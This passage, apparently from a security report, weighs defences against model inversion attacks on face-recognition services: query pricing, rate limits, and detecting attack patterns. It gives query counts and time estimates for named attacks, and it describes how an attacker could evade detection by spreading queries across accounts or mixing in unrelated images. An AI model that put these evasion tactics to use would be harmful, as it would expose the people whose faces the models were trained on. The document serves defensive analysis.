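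Reported query counts for BREP-MI differ more widely. Kahla and colleagues report 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Nguyen and colleagues counted about 18 million queries in total, or 60,000 per person if they attacked the same 300 people. The stopping rule could explain much of the gap, since 1,000 unsuccessful rounds of 33 queries add 33,000.

At these prices, charging for queries deters only the least efficient attacks. Raising the price tenfold would increase the cost of a SMILE attack on one person to $35, and honest customers would also pay ten times as much.

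Limiting the query rate slows an attacker. Kahla and colleagues noted in 2022 that Google's Cloud Vision service capped queries per minute and that other services might ban customers for unusually high volumes. At 60 queries a minute, SMILE would take about an hour per person, RLB-MI 22 hours and LOKT 147 days. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would lengthen these times to 3.5 days, 80 days and 35 years. An office that checks 500 employees' faces on arrival and departure sends 1,000 queries a day, so a much lower cap would start to block ordinary customers.

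Lower query caps reduce what an attacker learns. Li and colleagues used 40,000 generated faces to find the 2,000 people with the most matches, then tried to find the same people with fewer faces. With the CelebA generator, they found half of them using 2,500 faces. Using 500, they found 31.5%, not far above the 23% expected from a random list.

### Spotting an attack among ordinary queries

Li and colleagues argue that a provider could easily detect a search for one person, because it produces a long run of similar faces, and could then cut the attacker off. They did not build or test such a detector. Ordinary customers also send runs of similar faces, because a door camera may photograph the same person several times in a few seconds, and the same employees return every day.

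Some attacks would be easier to detect than others. BREP-MI requests labels for 32 neighbouring faces at a time, which makes an obvious pattern. GAMIN, which starts with no knowledge of the data, sends images of pure noise that few customers would have reason to submit. SMILE's first 2,500 queries show unrelated faces, and only the last 1,000 concentrate on one person. LOKT's queries cover all the classes, so a detector that looked for repeated attempts at one face could miss them.

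An attacker who expects such checks could spread the queries over several accounts or a longer period, or mix them with unrelated pictures. A provider can make this harder by verifying customers' identities and counting queries per model as well as per account.

A practical query limit would not stop attacks that need very few queries. Attribute inference can take two queries per person when the hidden feature has only two possible values, and the reconstructions from face-comparison scores took 100. The provider has to counter these attacks by controlling what each reply contains and who can read it.
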